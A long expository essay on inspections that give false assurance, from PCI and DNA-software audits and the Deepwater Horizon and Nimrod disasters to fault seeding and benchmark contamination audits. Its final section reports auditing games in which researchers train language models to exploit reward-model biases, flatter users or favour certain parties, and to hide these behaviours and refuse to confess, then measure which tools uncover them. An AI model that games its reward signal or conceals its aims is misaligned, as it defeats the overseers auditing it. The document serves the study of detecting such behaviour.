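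Russo's explanation also fits Heartland badly. According to Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009), the company passed in April 2008 and later fell out of compliance. But the flaw in the web form was already years old by then. If the flaw broke the standard, Heartland was non-compliant when it passed and the assessor missed this. Otherwise, a fully compliant company could have had the same flaw. Visa may have found other gaps that opened after April, but those can't explain how the intruders got in in 2007.

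The verdict also affected who would pay. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies and said it would seek fines from Heartland's partner banks, which could try to recover the money from Heartland. Heartland regained its certification in May 2009. In January 2010 it agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010). Visa's financial interest is a reason to want the evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make the verdict wrong.

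Proskauer's *Data Breach Class Action Fails* (2009) reports that a federal court dismissed a suit by shareholders who accused Heartland of misleading them about its security. The judge reasoned that a company can take security seriously and still suffer a breach. The case concerned what executives had told investors, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Heartland met PCI DSS.

### Evidence that certification prevents breaches

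Majka told the hearing that companies' efforts to comply had probably prevented many breaches. This is plausible, because PCI DSS forbids companies to keep the data from a card's magnetic stripe, which leaves less stored data for thieves to steal. Carr described the theft of data in transit as relatively new, which might mean that stored data had become harder to steal. It also suggests that attackers can adapt to a standard, as they can to airport screening.

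But Majka was stating a belief about breaches that didn't happen. About 90 percent of large US merchants had validated their compliance by then, so if certification made no difference, about 90 percent of breaches at large merchants would occur at certified ones. A much lower share would be encouraging, but we can't calculate that share from Majka's "few instances" without the total number of breaches. Even a proper comparison could mislead, because companies that get certified early may also spend more on security in other ways.

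The subcommittee's chair, Yvette Clarke, cited stronger figures for a change in technology. After British banks began issuing cards with chips, annual losses on the transactions that chips protect fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. This comparison can't rule out other causes, but it measures actual losses. However, counterfeit fraud against British customers rose as criminals used the cards in countries without the technology.

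The case for certification is reasonable but largely untested. Insurers or card networks could test it by publishing breach rates for certified and uncertified companies of similar size and type.

### DNA software audits that could meet the standard

An audit can also satisfy every requirement of a standard without achieving the standard's purpose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in audits of software that US crime laboratories use to interpret DNA.

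The software compares DNA from a crime scene, often a mixture from several people, with a suspect's and reports the strength of the match as a likelihood ratio. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in casework. One purpose of the relevant standard, ASB 018, is to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle reliably. Federal courts have excluded results because a sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested.

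Jin and colleagues checked five audit reports from four laboratories against the standard, reading each requirement as leniently as its wording allowed. On that reading, all five audits could pass, yet none used the errors it found to restrict the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyse.

Much of the problem comes from words such as "address" and "consider". For example, an analyst must tell the software how many people contributed to a mixture, and the standard requires laboratories to "consider" the effect of an incorrect number. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. But when laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland measured the software's error rates, they gave it the true number, so their figures leave out a common source of mistakes.

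Maryland's audit found that the software missed up to 16 percent of true contributors and wrongly implicated up to 1.3 percent of other people. The report concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but never defined an acceptable error rate. The New York audit claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct some errors, but didn't test whether analysts could.

These findings show what the standard permits, not that laboratories exploited it. Only Maryland's report claims compliance, and three of the five predate the standard's publication in 2020. A stricter reader might have failed some of them. The sample is also small, with five of probably about 100 such audits, all on one program, STRmix. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software, which gives them useful experience but also a professional stake.

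Passing a lenient check can still affect a defendant's case, because at least one federal court has counted compliance with ASB 018 in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, had fabricated evidence and written auditors' conclusions for them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer also alleged that audit firms then approved the reports without checking them.

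Delve disputes the claims and says the similarities between its customers' reports come from standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Oliver found the allegations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them.

Delve's explanation could account for similar wording. Jin and colleagues found similar language in different laboratories' DNA audits, and partly attributed it to a template from the software's developer. But a template would not explain auditors' conclusions written before anyone had tested the controls. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says that an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports found such conclusions, but Captain Compliance is a vendor repeating someone else's analysis. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, because they should show who tested each control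 and when.

If the allegations are true, these reports gave no information about security, though Delve's customers may not have known this. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could still face legal consequences.

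## Safety tests misread before the Deepwater Horizon and Nimrod disasters

An inspection can fail even when it uses the right test in the right place at the right time. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon ran such a test on the oil well below them. It repeatedly detected a leak, but the crew decided that the well had passed. About two hours later, gas from the well exploded on the rig. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

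The well was called Macondo. The oil company BP was in charge of it, and Transocean supplied the rig and the drilling crew.

### The positive pressure test

The rig had finished drilling, and its last job was to close the well so that another rig could later start production. A steel tube called the *casing* lined the well. At the bottom, a contractor had pumped cement to keep out the oil and gas in the surrounding rock. The weight of the heavy drilling fluid, known as *mud*, also held them back. BP planned to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, before adding another barrier. During that stage, the cement would be the only barrier inside the well.

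Late that morning the crew ran a *positive pressure test*, which checks whether fluid can leak out of the casing. They shut the well at the *blowout preventer*, a stack of valves on the sea floor, and pumped in extra fluid. A leak would have made the pressure fall, but it held at 2,680 pounds per square inch (psi) for 30 minutes, according to *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014).

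The pressure test was a valid check of the casing, which passed. But a plug left over from the cementing work shielded the bottom of the well from the pressure, so the result would have been the same whether the cement was good, bad or missing (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The pass may still have influenced the crew. When fluid went missing later that day, they blamed a leaking seal in the blowout preventer. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) gives the earlier pass as one reason they would have readily believed this explanation.

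### The negative pressure test

A *negative pressure test* checks whether anything can leak into the well. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, lets out any trapped pressure and waits. If the well is sealed, the pressure stays at zero and no fluid flows out. This was the only test at Macondo that could check the cement at the bottom.

To lower the pressure, the crew pumped seawater down the *drill pipe*, which ran from the rig into the well. The seawater pushed the mud up towards the *riser*, the wide pipe between the blowout preventer and the rig. A thick fluid called a *spacer* kept the seawater and mud from mixing. The crew then closed a rubber seal around the drill pipe so the heavy fluids in the riser no longer pressed on the well.

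A narrower tube, the *kill line*, also connected the rig to the well. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) compares the drill pipe and the kill line to two straws in the same glass of water, which should show the same pressure. These were the main readings:

| Time | What the crew did | Reading to expect from a sealed well | Actual reading |
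|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 pm | Closed the rubber seal | About 1,600 psi on the drill pipe | 2,325 psi |
| 4:58 pm | Let fluid out of the drill pipe, then shut it | 0 psi | 260 psi at the lowest, then 1,262 psi |
| 5:26 pm | Tried again after tightening the seal | 3 to 5 barrels of fluid, then 0 psi | 15 barrels, then 773 psi |
| 5:53 pm | Let fluid out of the kill line | 0 psi on the drill pipe | 0 psi, then 1,400 psi |
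| About 7:15 pm | Watched the open kill line for 30 minutes | No flow, and 0 psi on the drill pipe | No flow, but 1,400 psi on the drill pipe |

The first reading was a sign that some spacer had stayed below the seal. The US Chemical Safety Board attributes the leftover spacer partly to the rig's pumps, which moved less seawater per stroke than the procedure assumed. Nobody on the rig appears to have calculated what the pressure should have been, so 2,325 psi didn't look wrong to anyone.

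After the second reading, the crew noticed that the fluid level in the riser was falling. They concluded that the rubber seal was leaking, tightened it and topped up the riser. A leak was a plausible explanation for the 1,262 psi, because such leaks are fairly common, but it could not explain why the pressure rose again once the seal was tight. The pressure would probably have risen above 773 psi if the crew hadn't immediately started letting fluid out again.

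The 1,400 psi reading was the clearest sign. Later analysis showed that it was roughly the surface pressure to expect with no cement at the bottom of the well.

### How the failure became a pass

The men on the rig noticed the 1,400 psi and discussed it at length. BP's two senior representatives there, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, were changing shifts. According to BP's witnesses, the Transocean supervisor Jason Anderson told them that the pressure came from a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid in the riser pressed down on the rubber seal and the seal passed the pressure on to the well below.

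Every industry expert the National Commission's investigators spoke to said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, the pressure would have gone away when the crew let fluid out.

Five days after the disaster, Kaluza sent colleagues a detailed explanation of the theory, and a BP vice-president replied with more than 500 question marks. The court thought the theory more likely came from Kaluza than from Anderson, who died in the explosion and couldn't give his own account.

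Vidrine had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, the line BP had named for the test in its permit application. They opened the line and watched it for 30 minutes, and nothing came out. At 7:55 pm BP's representatives declared the test a success, although the drill pipe was still at 1,400 psi.

The kill line was blocked, and the court found that BP's spacer had probably clogged it. The National Commission considered this possible, but also mentioned a valve closed by mistake and gas that had frozen into solid hydrates. BP had made the spacer from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, because it believed it could dump the material at sea after using it in the well, instead of paying to dispose of it as hazardous waste. The supplier had warned that the material might clog narrow openings.

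A blocked line shows no flow whether or not the well is leaking, so watching it for 30 minutes provided no information about the cement. The crew didn't know the line was blocked, but the pressure in the drill pipe gave them a strong reason to suspect it. Both tubes led to the same well, yet one showed 1,400 psi and the other showed nothing, so at least one reading was misleading.

Some invented numbers show how much the second reading could have helped even if the crew had allowed for a blockage. Suppose that the chance of a leak was 2 percent before the test, that a leaking well always produces 1,400 psi on the drill pipe, and that a sealed well does so for some harmless reason once in 1,000 tests. The drill pipe reading then raises the chance of a leak to 95 percent. If the kill line has a one in ten chance of being blocked, seeing no flow from it lowers this to

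(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 67%

The well would still be twice as likely to be leaking as sealed.

Vidrine had one more chance to catch the mistake just before 9 pm, when he spoke by phone to Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston. According to notes of an interview with Hafle that July, he told Vidrine that a properly arranged test can't show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. Vidrine said he had watched the kill line for half an hour without seeing a drip, and Hafle assumed there was no problem. The court estimated that the crew had another 36 minutes after the call to shut the well and prevent the blowout. Vidrine instead had them carry on replacing mud with seawater.

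### How the court shared the blame

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that the expert witnesses all agreed that a passing test shows no pressure if the crew is monitoring pressure, and no flow if it is monitoring flow. It quoted Transocean's expert, Calvin Barnhill, who said that when a result is inconclusive, "the tie goes to the failed test". The court concluded that the 1,400 psi ruled out a pass, whatever the kill line showed.

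The court held both BP and Transocean responsible for the misreading, because Transocean's crew agreed with the result and had the authority to stop work. It blamed BP more because BP had the final say, had chosen the unusual spacer and had moved the test away from the drill pipe, and because BP's representative had heard Hafle's objection. For the disaster as a whole, which involved many failures besides the misread test, the court assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton, the cement contractor, which also helped to monitor the well.

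The court also thought the pass had probably made people on the rig believe that any trouble was safely behind cement. Between 9:08 and 9:14 pm the drill pipe pressure rose by 246 psi while the pumps were off, and there is no evidence that anyone recognised this as a warning. If the court is right, the false assurance also made the crew less attentive, and their attention was the next safeguard.

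### Allowing for hindsight

Because investigators knew that the well had blown out, every odd reading could look to them like an obvious warning. The US Chemical Safety Board cautions against judging the crew in hindsight and argues that they did what made sense to them at the time. They had regained control of this well several times before. Colleagues had told each other that the cement job had gone well, and Anderson had a reputation for good decisions. Vidrine recalled taking part in about 50 earlier negative tests and knew of none that had failed.

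The Board sees strong signs of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Vidrine's record of 50 passed tests may have added to it, although 50 passes are too few to rule out an occasional failure. He had also never knowingly seen a failed test, so he had no practice in recognising one.

The crew deserves more allowance for misjudging some pressure readings than others. They had no figure to compare with the 2,325 psi, and working out that spacer had stayed below the seal would have taken some investigation. The court made a similar allowance for a slight rise in pressure just after 9 pm, which it said a competent person might have missed.

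The argument that the warning was clear only in hindsight is much weaker for the 1,400 psi reading. Vidrine told BP's investigators that the results had looked "squirrely" to him, and that he had kept talking about the pressure until the drilling crew found it funny. Hafle apparently also noticed the contradiction before the explosion, although the notes of what he said date from after the disaster.

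### Pass criteria fixed in advance

BP's procedures gave the rig crew almost no guidance on the negative test. The final version from the drilling fluid supplier only told them to conduct it. Kaluza later admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." Neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure, though other BP representatives routinely calculated the readings they expected.

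The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that a test procedure should give the expected pressures and volumes, the criteria for passing, and instructions for dealing with odd readings. Vidrine and Kaluza both described success in terms of flow and left out pressure, even though the experts at the trial agreed that the basic criterion was already common knowledge. A written rule would have settled what counted as a pass before anyone had a reason to prefer one answer.

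The well would have passed under a poor rule such as "no flow from the kill line for 30 minutes." A better rule might require zero pressure and no flow on both lines, and let the crew discount a bad reading only if they fix the supposed cause and the next full test is clean. It might also require a call to shore after a second failure.

Under that rule, the 1,262 psi reading would have counted as a failure. The crew would have been allowed to tighten the leaking seal and test again. The 773 psi reading would then have been a second failure, and Vidrine or Kaluza would have called Houston at about 5:30 pm, more than three hours before oil and gas began to enter the well again. The bladder effect would not have been an acceptable explanation for the pressure, because the crew had no way to fix it and then show that the pressure had gone.

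Stricter criteria also cause more false alarms. Even a sealed well would fail the first test if a rubber seal leaked, and the crew would lose time repeating it. That delay is minor compared with a blowout, but a crew eager to move on to its next job would notice it every time. People may also ignore a written rule. BP's instructions said to run the test on the kill line, but the crew began on the drill pipe, which happened to be the better choice.

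### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The deeper causes included design flaws about 30 years old, according to Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review of the accident.

A year or two before the crash, contractors had prepared a *safety case* for the Nimrod, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) explains that new systems in British defence, nuclear power and rail need one before they can be approved. Some AI developers now plan to write them for their models. The Nimrod's contractors produced a large amount of paperwork declaring the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks, which Haddon-Cave calls "paper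 safety".

At Macondo, people explained away a test that had found the fault. The main problem with the Nimrod's safety case was that the people who prepared it assumed what they should have tested. The official 2009 review found a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left 40 percent of the hazards on its list "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified".

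Thirty years of flying is limited evidence of safety. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 30 years without a certain kind of failure, with no other evidence, justify only even odds of another 30 without one. The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, whereas pipes and seals age. A safety case was supposed to look for dangers that the flying record could not rule out, by tracing where fuel could leak and what it would touch.

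Fixed criteria could have helped here too, if the authors had agreed beforehand not to call the aircraft safe while a fire hazard was unresolved. But such a rule works only on hazards that somebody has looked for and described honestly.

Safety cases may still be useful in general, and a well-made one may well expose dangers that nobody would otherwise have noticed. According to Habli and colleagues, supporters have defended safety cases with theories of how arguments work and with common sense. But neither defence measures how often safety cases expose such dangers, so a reader can't tell how much a favourable one should lower their estimate of the odds of a serious hazard.

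### Which parts were probative blindness

Rae and Alexander use the term *probative blindness* for safety work that gives people unjustified assurance. "Probative" means able to prove something, so a useful check is whether the work would have produced a different result if the danger had been present.

The Nimrod's safety case best fits the term "false assurance". If the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe, they would probably have reached the same conclusion whether or not it was. The 30 minutes spent watching a blocked kill line on Deepwater Horizon also fit. The positive pressure test was a sound test of the casing, so it fits only if someone took it as evidence about the cement.

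The drill pipe readings on the Deepwater Horizon differed sharply from those of a sealed well, so a more sensitive gauge would not have helped people who had already seen 1,400 psi and explained it away. They needed a rule for interpreting the reading, or someone with the authority to overrule them. On the Nimrod, such a rule would have been of little use until somebody examined the fuel pipes properly.

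Arguably, the whole procedure at Macondo was blind, including the discussion and the switch to another line. A crew that keeps testing until it gets a result it can accept will pass some leaking wells, however good the gauges are. One disaster can't show how often this happens, and neither can Vidrine's 50 passes, since most of those wells were probably sealed. An oil company could estimate the rate by giving crews recorded readings from both leaking and sealed wells, without telling them which is which, and counting how many of the leaking wells they pass.

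## Planting known faults to measure what an inspection misses

Covert airport tests and mutation testing use planted faults to measure an inspection's miss rate. Planted faults can also help estimate how many natural faults an inspection missed. The difficulty is making the planted faults resemble the natural ones.

### Error seeding

Suppose a software team wants to know how many faults its reviewers miss. A colleague plants 50 faults in a copy of the program without telling the reviewers where they are. The reviewers find 20 of the planted faults and 12 natural ones, which were already there.

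They found 40 percent of the planted faults. If the natural faults are equally easy to find, the 12 they found are also about 40 percent of the total, so the program had about

12 / 0.4 = 30

natural faults, of which 18 remain. This method is called *error seeding*.

The estimate is rough. The reviewers found 20 of the 50 planted faults, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the sensitivity is about 26 to 55 percent, which puts the number of natural faults between 22 and 45. The full uncertainty is larger, because this range ignores chance in which natural faults the reviewers found.

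If the reviewers had found no natural faults, the formula would give an estimate of zero, but the program could still have several. At a sensitivity of 40 percent, the chance of missing all the faults is 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, if there are five, and just under 5 percent if there are six. The team could therefore rule out six or more faults with 95 percent confidence, but not five. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 90 percent could rule out two or more with the same confidence.

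### Capture–recapture

*Capture–recapture* needs no planted faults. The name comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them and count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose two reviewers work separately. The first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The first reviewer's 20 faults can serve as planted faults for testing the second, who found half of them. The second reviewer's 15 faults are therefore about half of the total, which gives

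20 × 15 / 10 = 30

faults in all. Between them the reviewers found 25 different faults, so about 5 remain unseen.

This method works only if a fault that one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. Suppose the program has another 20 faults that neither reviewer can recognise. The reviewers' lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 5 unseen faults, when the true number is 25.

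The estimate can be far too low even when reviewers have some chance of finding every fault. Suppose a program has 20 easy faults, which each of two reviewers finds 90 percent of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 10 percent of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 22 faults and about 16.6 are on both lists, so the estimate is 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29. Together the reviewers have found about 27 faults, so they would conclude that about two are left, when there are actually about 33.

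The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise in different kinds of fault, because their lists then overlap less. But some faults are hard for almost everyone to find, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Threat image projection

Many countries require airports to plant fictitious threats in the X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice, called *threat image projection*. Software adds a picture of, say, a gun or an explosive to the image of a real bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

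This gives each screener a detection rate, which a few dozen covert tests across a whole country can't provide. But unlike a covert test, it measures only whether a screener notices a threat that is visible in the image. It doesn't test whether the X-ray machine would have shown a real threat, or whether the colleague who opens the bag would find it.

### Searching for rare things

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

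Players of the phone game Airport Scanner show the same pattern. They spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to missing rare items. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that one reason is that people look at fewer objects before giving up when targets are rare. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

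An exercise with threats in half the bags can therefore make screeners look much better at finding threats than they are on the job. If a screener misses 5 percent of threats in the exercise but 20 percent on the job, a clean result on the job multiplies the odds that a bag contains a threat by about 0.2, instead of the 0.05 suggested by the exercise.

Planting threats during ordinary work partly avoids this problem, and may also make screeners more alert. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a planted T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the other Ts and did not raise more false alarms.

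In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. If the same is true at airports, a screener who often sees planted guns may get better at finding guns but not at finding an unfamiliar type of bomb. The screener's rising score would then be poor evidence of their ability to find such bombs.

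### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

If natural faults in the error-seeding example are only half as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 that the reviewers found are 20 percent of the total instead of 40 percent. That leaves 48 natural faults undiscovered instead of 18.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined this problem for mutants, the small changes planted in code during mutation testing. They collected 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposed it. If the added test also detected at least one mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as *coupled* to mutants. A developer who had investigated that missed mutant might have written the test and found the fault earlier.

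By this measure, 73 percent of the faults were coupled to mutants and the other 95 faults were not. Just and colleagues thought better mutation tools could imitate 32 of the 95. For the other 63, about 17 percent of all the faults, they saw no suitable kind of mutant. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm, which a tool can't imitate by changing one symbol in a correct program. Developers fixed another seven by deleting code.

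The 73 percent figure also somewhat overstates how well mutants stand in for real faults. Many of the added tests ran code that no earlier test had run, which makes it easy to kill new mutants there. Among the added tests that ran no new code, only 59 percent killed a new mutant.

Faults that people plant by hand may have the opposite bias. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, but hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. Reviewers tested on hand-planted faults would look worse than they are. However, Just and colleagues point out that the real faults in that study came from one program of about 6,000 lines.

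Researchers also disagree about whether a high mutation score predicts that a test suite will find real faults. Just and colleagues found a moderate to strong correlation in most cases. Chen and colleagues describe a later study that found only a weak correlation when comparing suites of equal size, although they criticise this method of comparison.

### Audits for leaked test questions

Developers compare language models by their scores on *benchmarks*, which are sets of test questions, often public. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, which is called *contamination*, the model may score well from memory. Two papers from 2026 are about how much we can conclude when an audit finds no sign of contamination.

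*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) compared models' accuracy on the published wording of each question with their accuracy on two rewritten versions. A model that has memorised the wording should do better on the original. The audit covered five models on 200 arithmetic problems and 200 science questions, and all ten results were clean.

They then tested the audit by planting advantages of known size. In thousands of simulated audits, they altered some results so that the model was right only on the published wording. The table shows how often they detected the advantage on arithmetic problems:

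| Audit | 10-point advantage | 20-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions | 0% | 0% |
| 100 questions | 0% | 4% |
| 200 questions | 95% | 100% |
| 200 questions, full rule for reporting contamination | 5% | 58% |

The small audits failed because Opoku and Banahene use a very cautious margin of error for fewer than 200 questions, which comes to 27 points either way with 100 questions. The full rule is stricter because it must also exclude the possibility that the rewritten questions are simply harder. Opoku and Banahene judged this from only 60 unpublished problems, which left a lot of uncertainty. The full rule hardly ever raised a false alarm, but a clean result under it lowers the odds of a 10-point advantage by only about 5 percent.

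More questions would help with that problem, but the audit would still miss the part of a leak's benefit that carries over to rewritten questions, which can be most of it. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four small models on 100 of the arithmetic problems. Compared with problems that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on rewritten versions that the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference between these two gains, about 6 points.

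This was even clearer with the science questions, where the rewriting had left the answer options unchanged. A leak therefore raised one model's accuracy by 49 points on the original questions and 51 points on the rewritten ones. An audit comparing the two sets would find almost no gap, even with a million questions.

Their first attempt to plant this leak had failed. They trained the model on the letter of each correct answer, but the benchmark scored the text of the answers, and accuracy on the leaked questions fell. They noticed the failure because they had decided in advance how large an effect the leak must have to count. Without that check, they might have blamed the audit for missing a leak that gave the model no advantage.

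Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula that separates an audit that is too small from one that measures the wrong thing. Let a be the share of questions that leaked. The auditor picks a measurement, such as how well the model predicts a question's text, and takes it on some questions that leaked and some that did not. Let e be the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation among the questions that did not leak. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the leak, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the auditor needs about

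(2.49 / (a × e))²

questions. If a tenth of the questions leaked and e is 1, this is about 620 questions. If e is 0.5, it is about 2,480. If e is zero, the measurement is the same for leaked and other questions, and no number of questions is enough.

Shihab and colleagues tried the formula in nine cases with known leaks, and the recommended number of questions was too small every time. Simulating the planned audit beforehand gave a better estimate of how many were needed.

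A large e can also mislead. In six of Shihab and colleagues' earlier cases, the texts the model had seen and those it hadn't came from different collections. A program that read only the texts could easily tell the two groups apart, so the measurement may have picked up differences between the texts rather than the model's memory of them. Shihab and colleagues recommend running this text-only check before trusting an audit. Auditors outside the company that made a model face a further obstacle, because they usually have no questions that they know it was trained on.

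### What to report with a clean result

Opoku and Banahene recommend that auditors publish how often their own rule detects a planted advantage. An inspector in any field can do something similar. The valve factory's report might contain these four items:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reach | Cracks at least 2 millimetres long, on the outside and in the bore |
| Faults planted | 60 such cracks, in valves mixed into the inspector's ordinary work |
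| Share found | 57 of 60, which supports a sensitivity of at least 87 percent (with 95 percent confidence) |
| Resulting bound | A clean result cuts the odds of such a crack to about an eighth or less |

If 2 percent of valves have such a crack before inspection, at most about 0.25 percent of those that pass will have one. This assumes that false alarms are rare and that the planted cracks are as hard to find as natural ones.

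The factory could check the 0.25 percent directly by cutting open valves that passed. By the rule of three, it would have to cut open about 1,200 and find no cracks, but it made only 1,000.

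## What inspections of neural networks find and miss

The valve factory could measure its inspector's miss rate by planting cracks, and researchers can measure inspections of language models in a similar way. In an *auditing game*, they train a model to misbehave in a particular way and to hide it, then see whether auditors who haven't been told what the misbehavior is can find it.

### The 2025 auditing game

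In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game of this kind. They planted a fault involving *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. A language model that prioritizes high scores over its users' interests may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

They made such a model from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to the research round-up *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* (2025). They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it on conversations in which the assistant exploited 47 of these biases. The model began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate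 habits.

Four teams then tried to discover the hidden aim:

| Teams | Access | Found the aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Sparse autoencoders | Yes, both |
| One | Training data and unrestricted prompting, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes |
| One | Only the interface that ordinary customers use | No |

The teams with sparse autoencoders quickly found features related to the biases of reward models. The third team made the model begin its answer as if writing private notes about what not to mention, and the rest of the answer revealed the model's aim.

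This was a success for internal inspection, though the third team showed that the aim could also be found without it. The game can't provide a general detection rate, because all four teams were looking for the same planted fault. Even for that fault, three successes in four independent attempts would be compatible with any detection rate from 19 to 99 percent.

After the game, the researchers compared eight techniques. Searching the training data and examining autoencoder features worked best, but keyword searches worked only for people who already knew what to look for. The invented documents also stated the biases outright, while an ordinary model's training data may not describe its faults.

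### AuditBench's 56 models

People can't play the same auditing game twice because they remember the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI agent that starts afresh each time, and it has 56 models with planted faults rather than one.

Each model in the study was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, with one of 14 behaviours added. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others are rarer. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

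Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests where the model had behaved that way.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. The researchers collected confessions and had another language model rewrite them as answers that revealed nothing. They trained half of the models only to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half also to avoid the original confessions, which made that half more secretive. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

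The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. At the end of each run it had to list ten behaviours the model might be hiding, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The investigator did 16 runs on every model in each of the 13 set-ups, for a total of 11,648 runs.

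### Success rates by tool and training method

*Black-box* tools work only with a model's inputs and outputs. AuditBench included three that use unusual prompts. *Prefilling* forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. *User sampling* makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* gives it raw text to continue, with no conversation around it. In the "assisted" versions of these tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent.

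The five *white-box* tools read or change a model's activations. They included a sparse autoencoder and an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the five were forms of *steering*, in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards, for example, honesty.

These are some of the success rates over all 56 models:

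| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The sparse autoencoder helped little with any group of models. How much white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

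| Behaviour learned from | Secrecy training | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Also penalised confessions | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Conversations | Also penalised confessions | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

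These effects roughly cancel out, so the five tools made almost no difference on average. Excluding steering towards honesty, the other four averaged about 3 points better than chat alone.

The best tool's success depended heavily on the training method. Assisted text completion found the behaviour in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups of models that had learned it from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent, so it must have averaged only about 31 percent on the models that had learned from conversations. Asking a model to continue a document probably works best when it learned the behaviour from documents.

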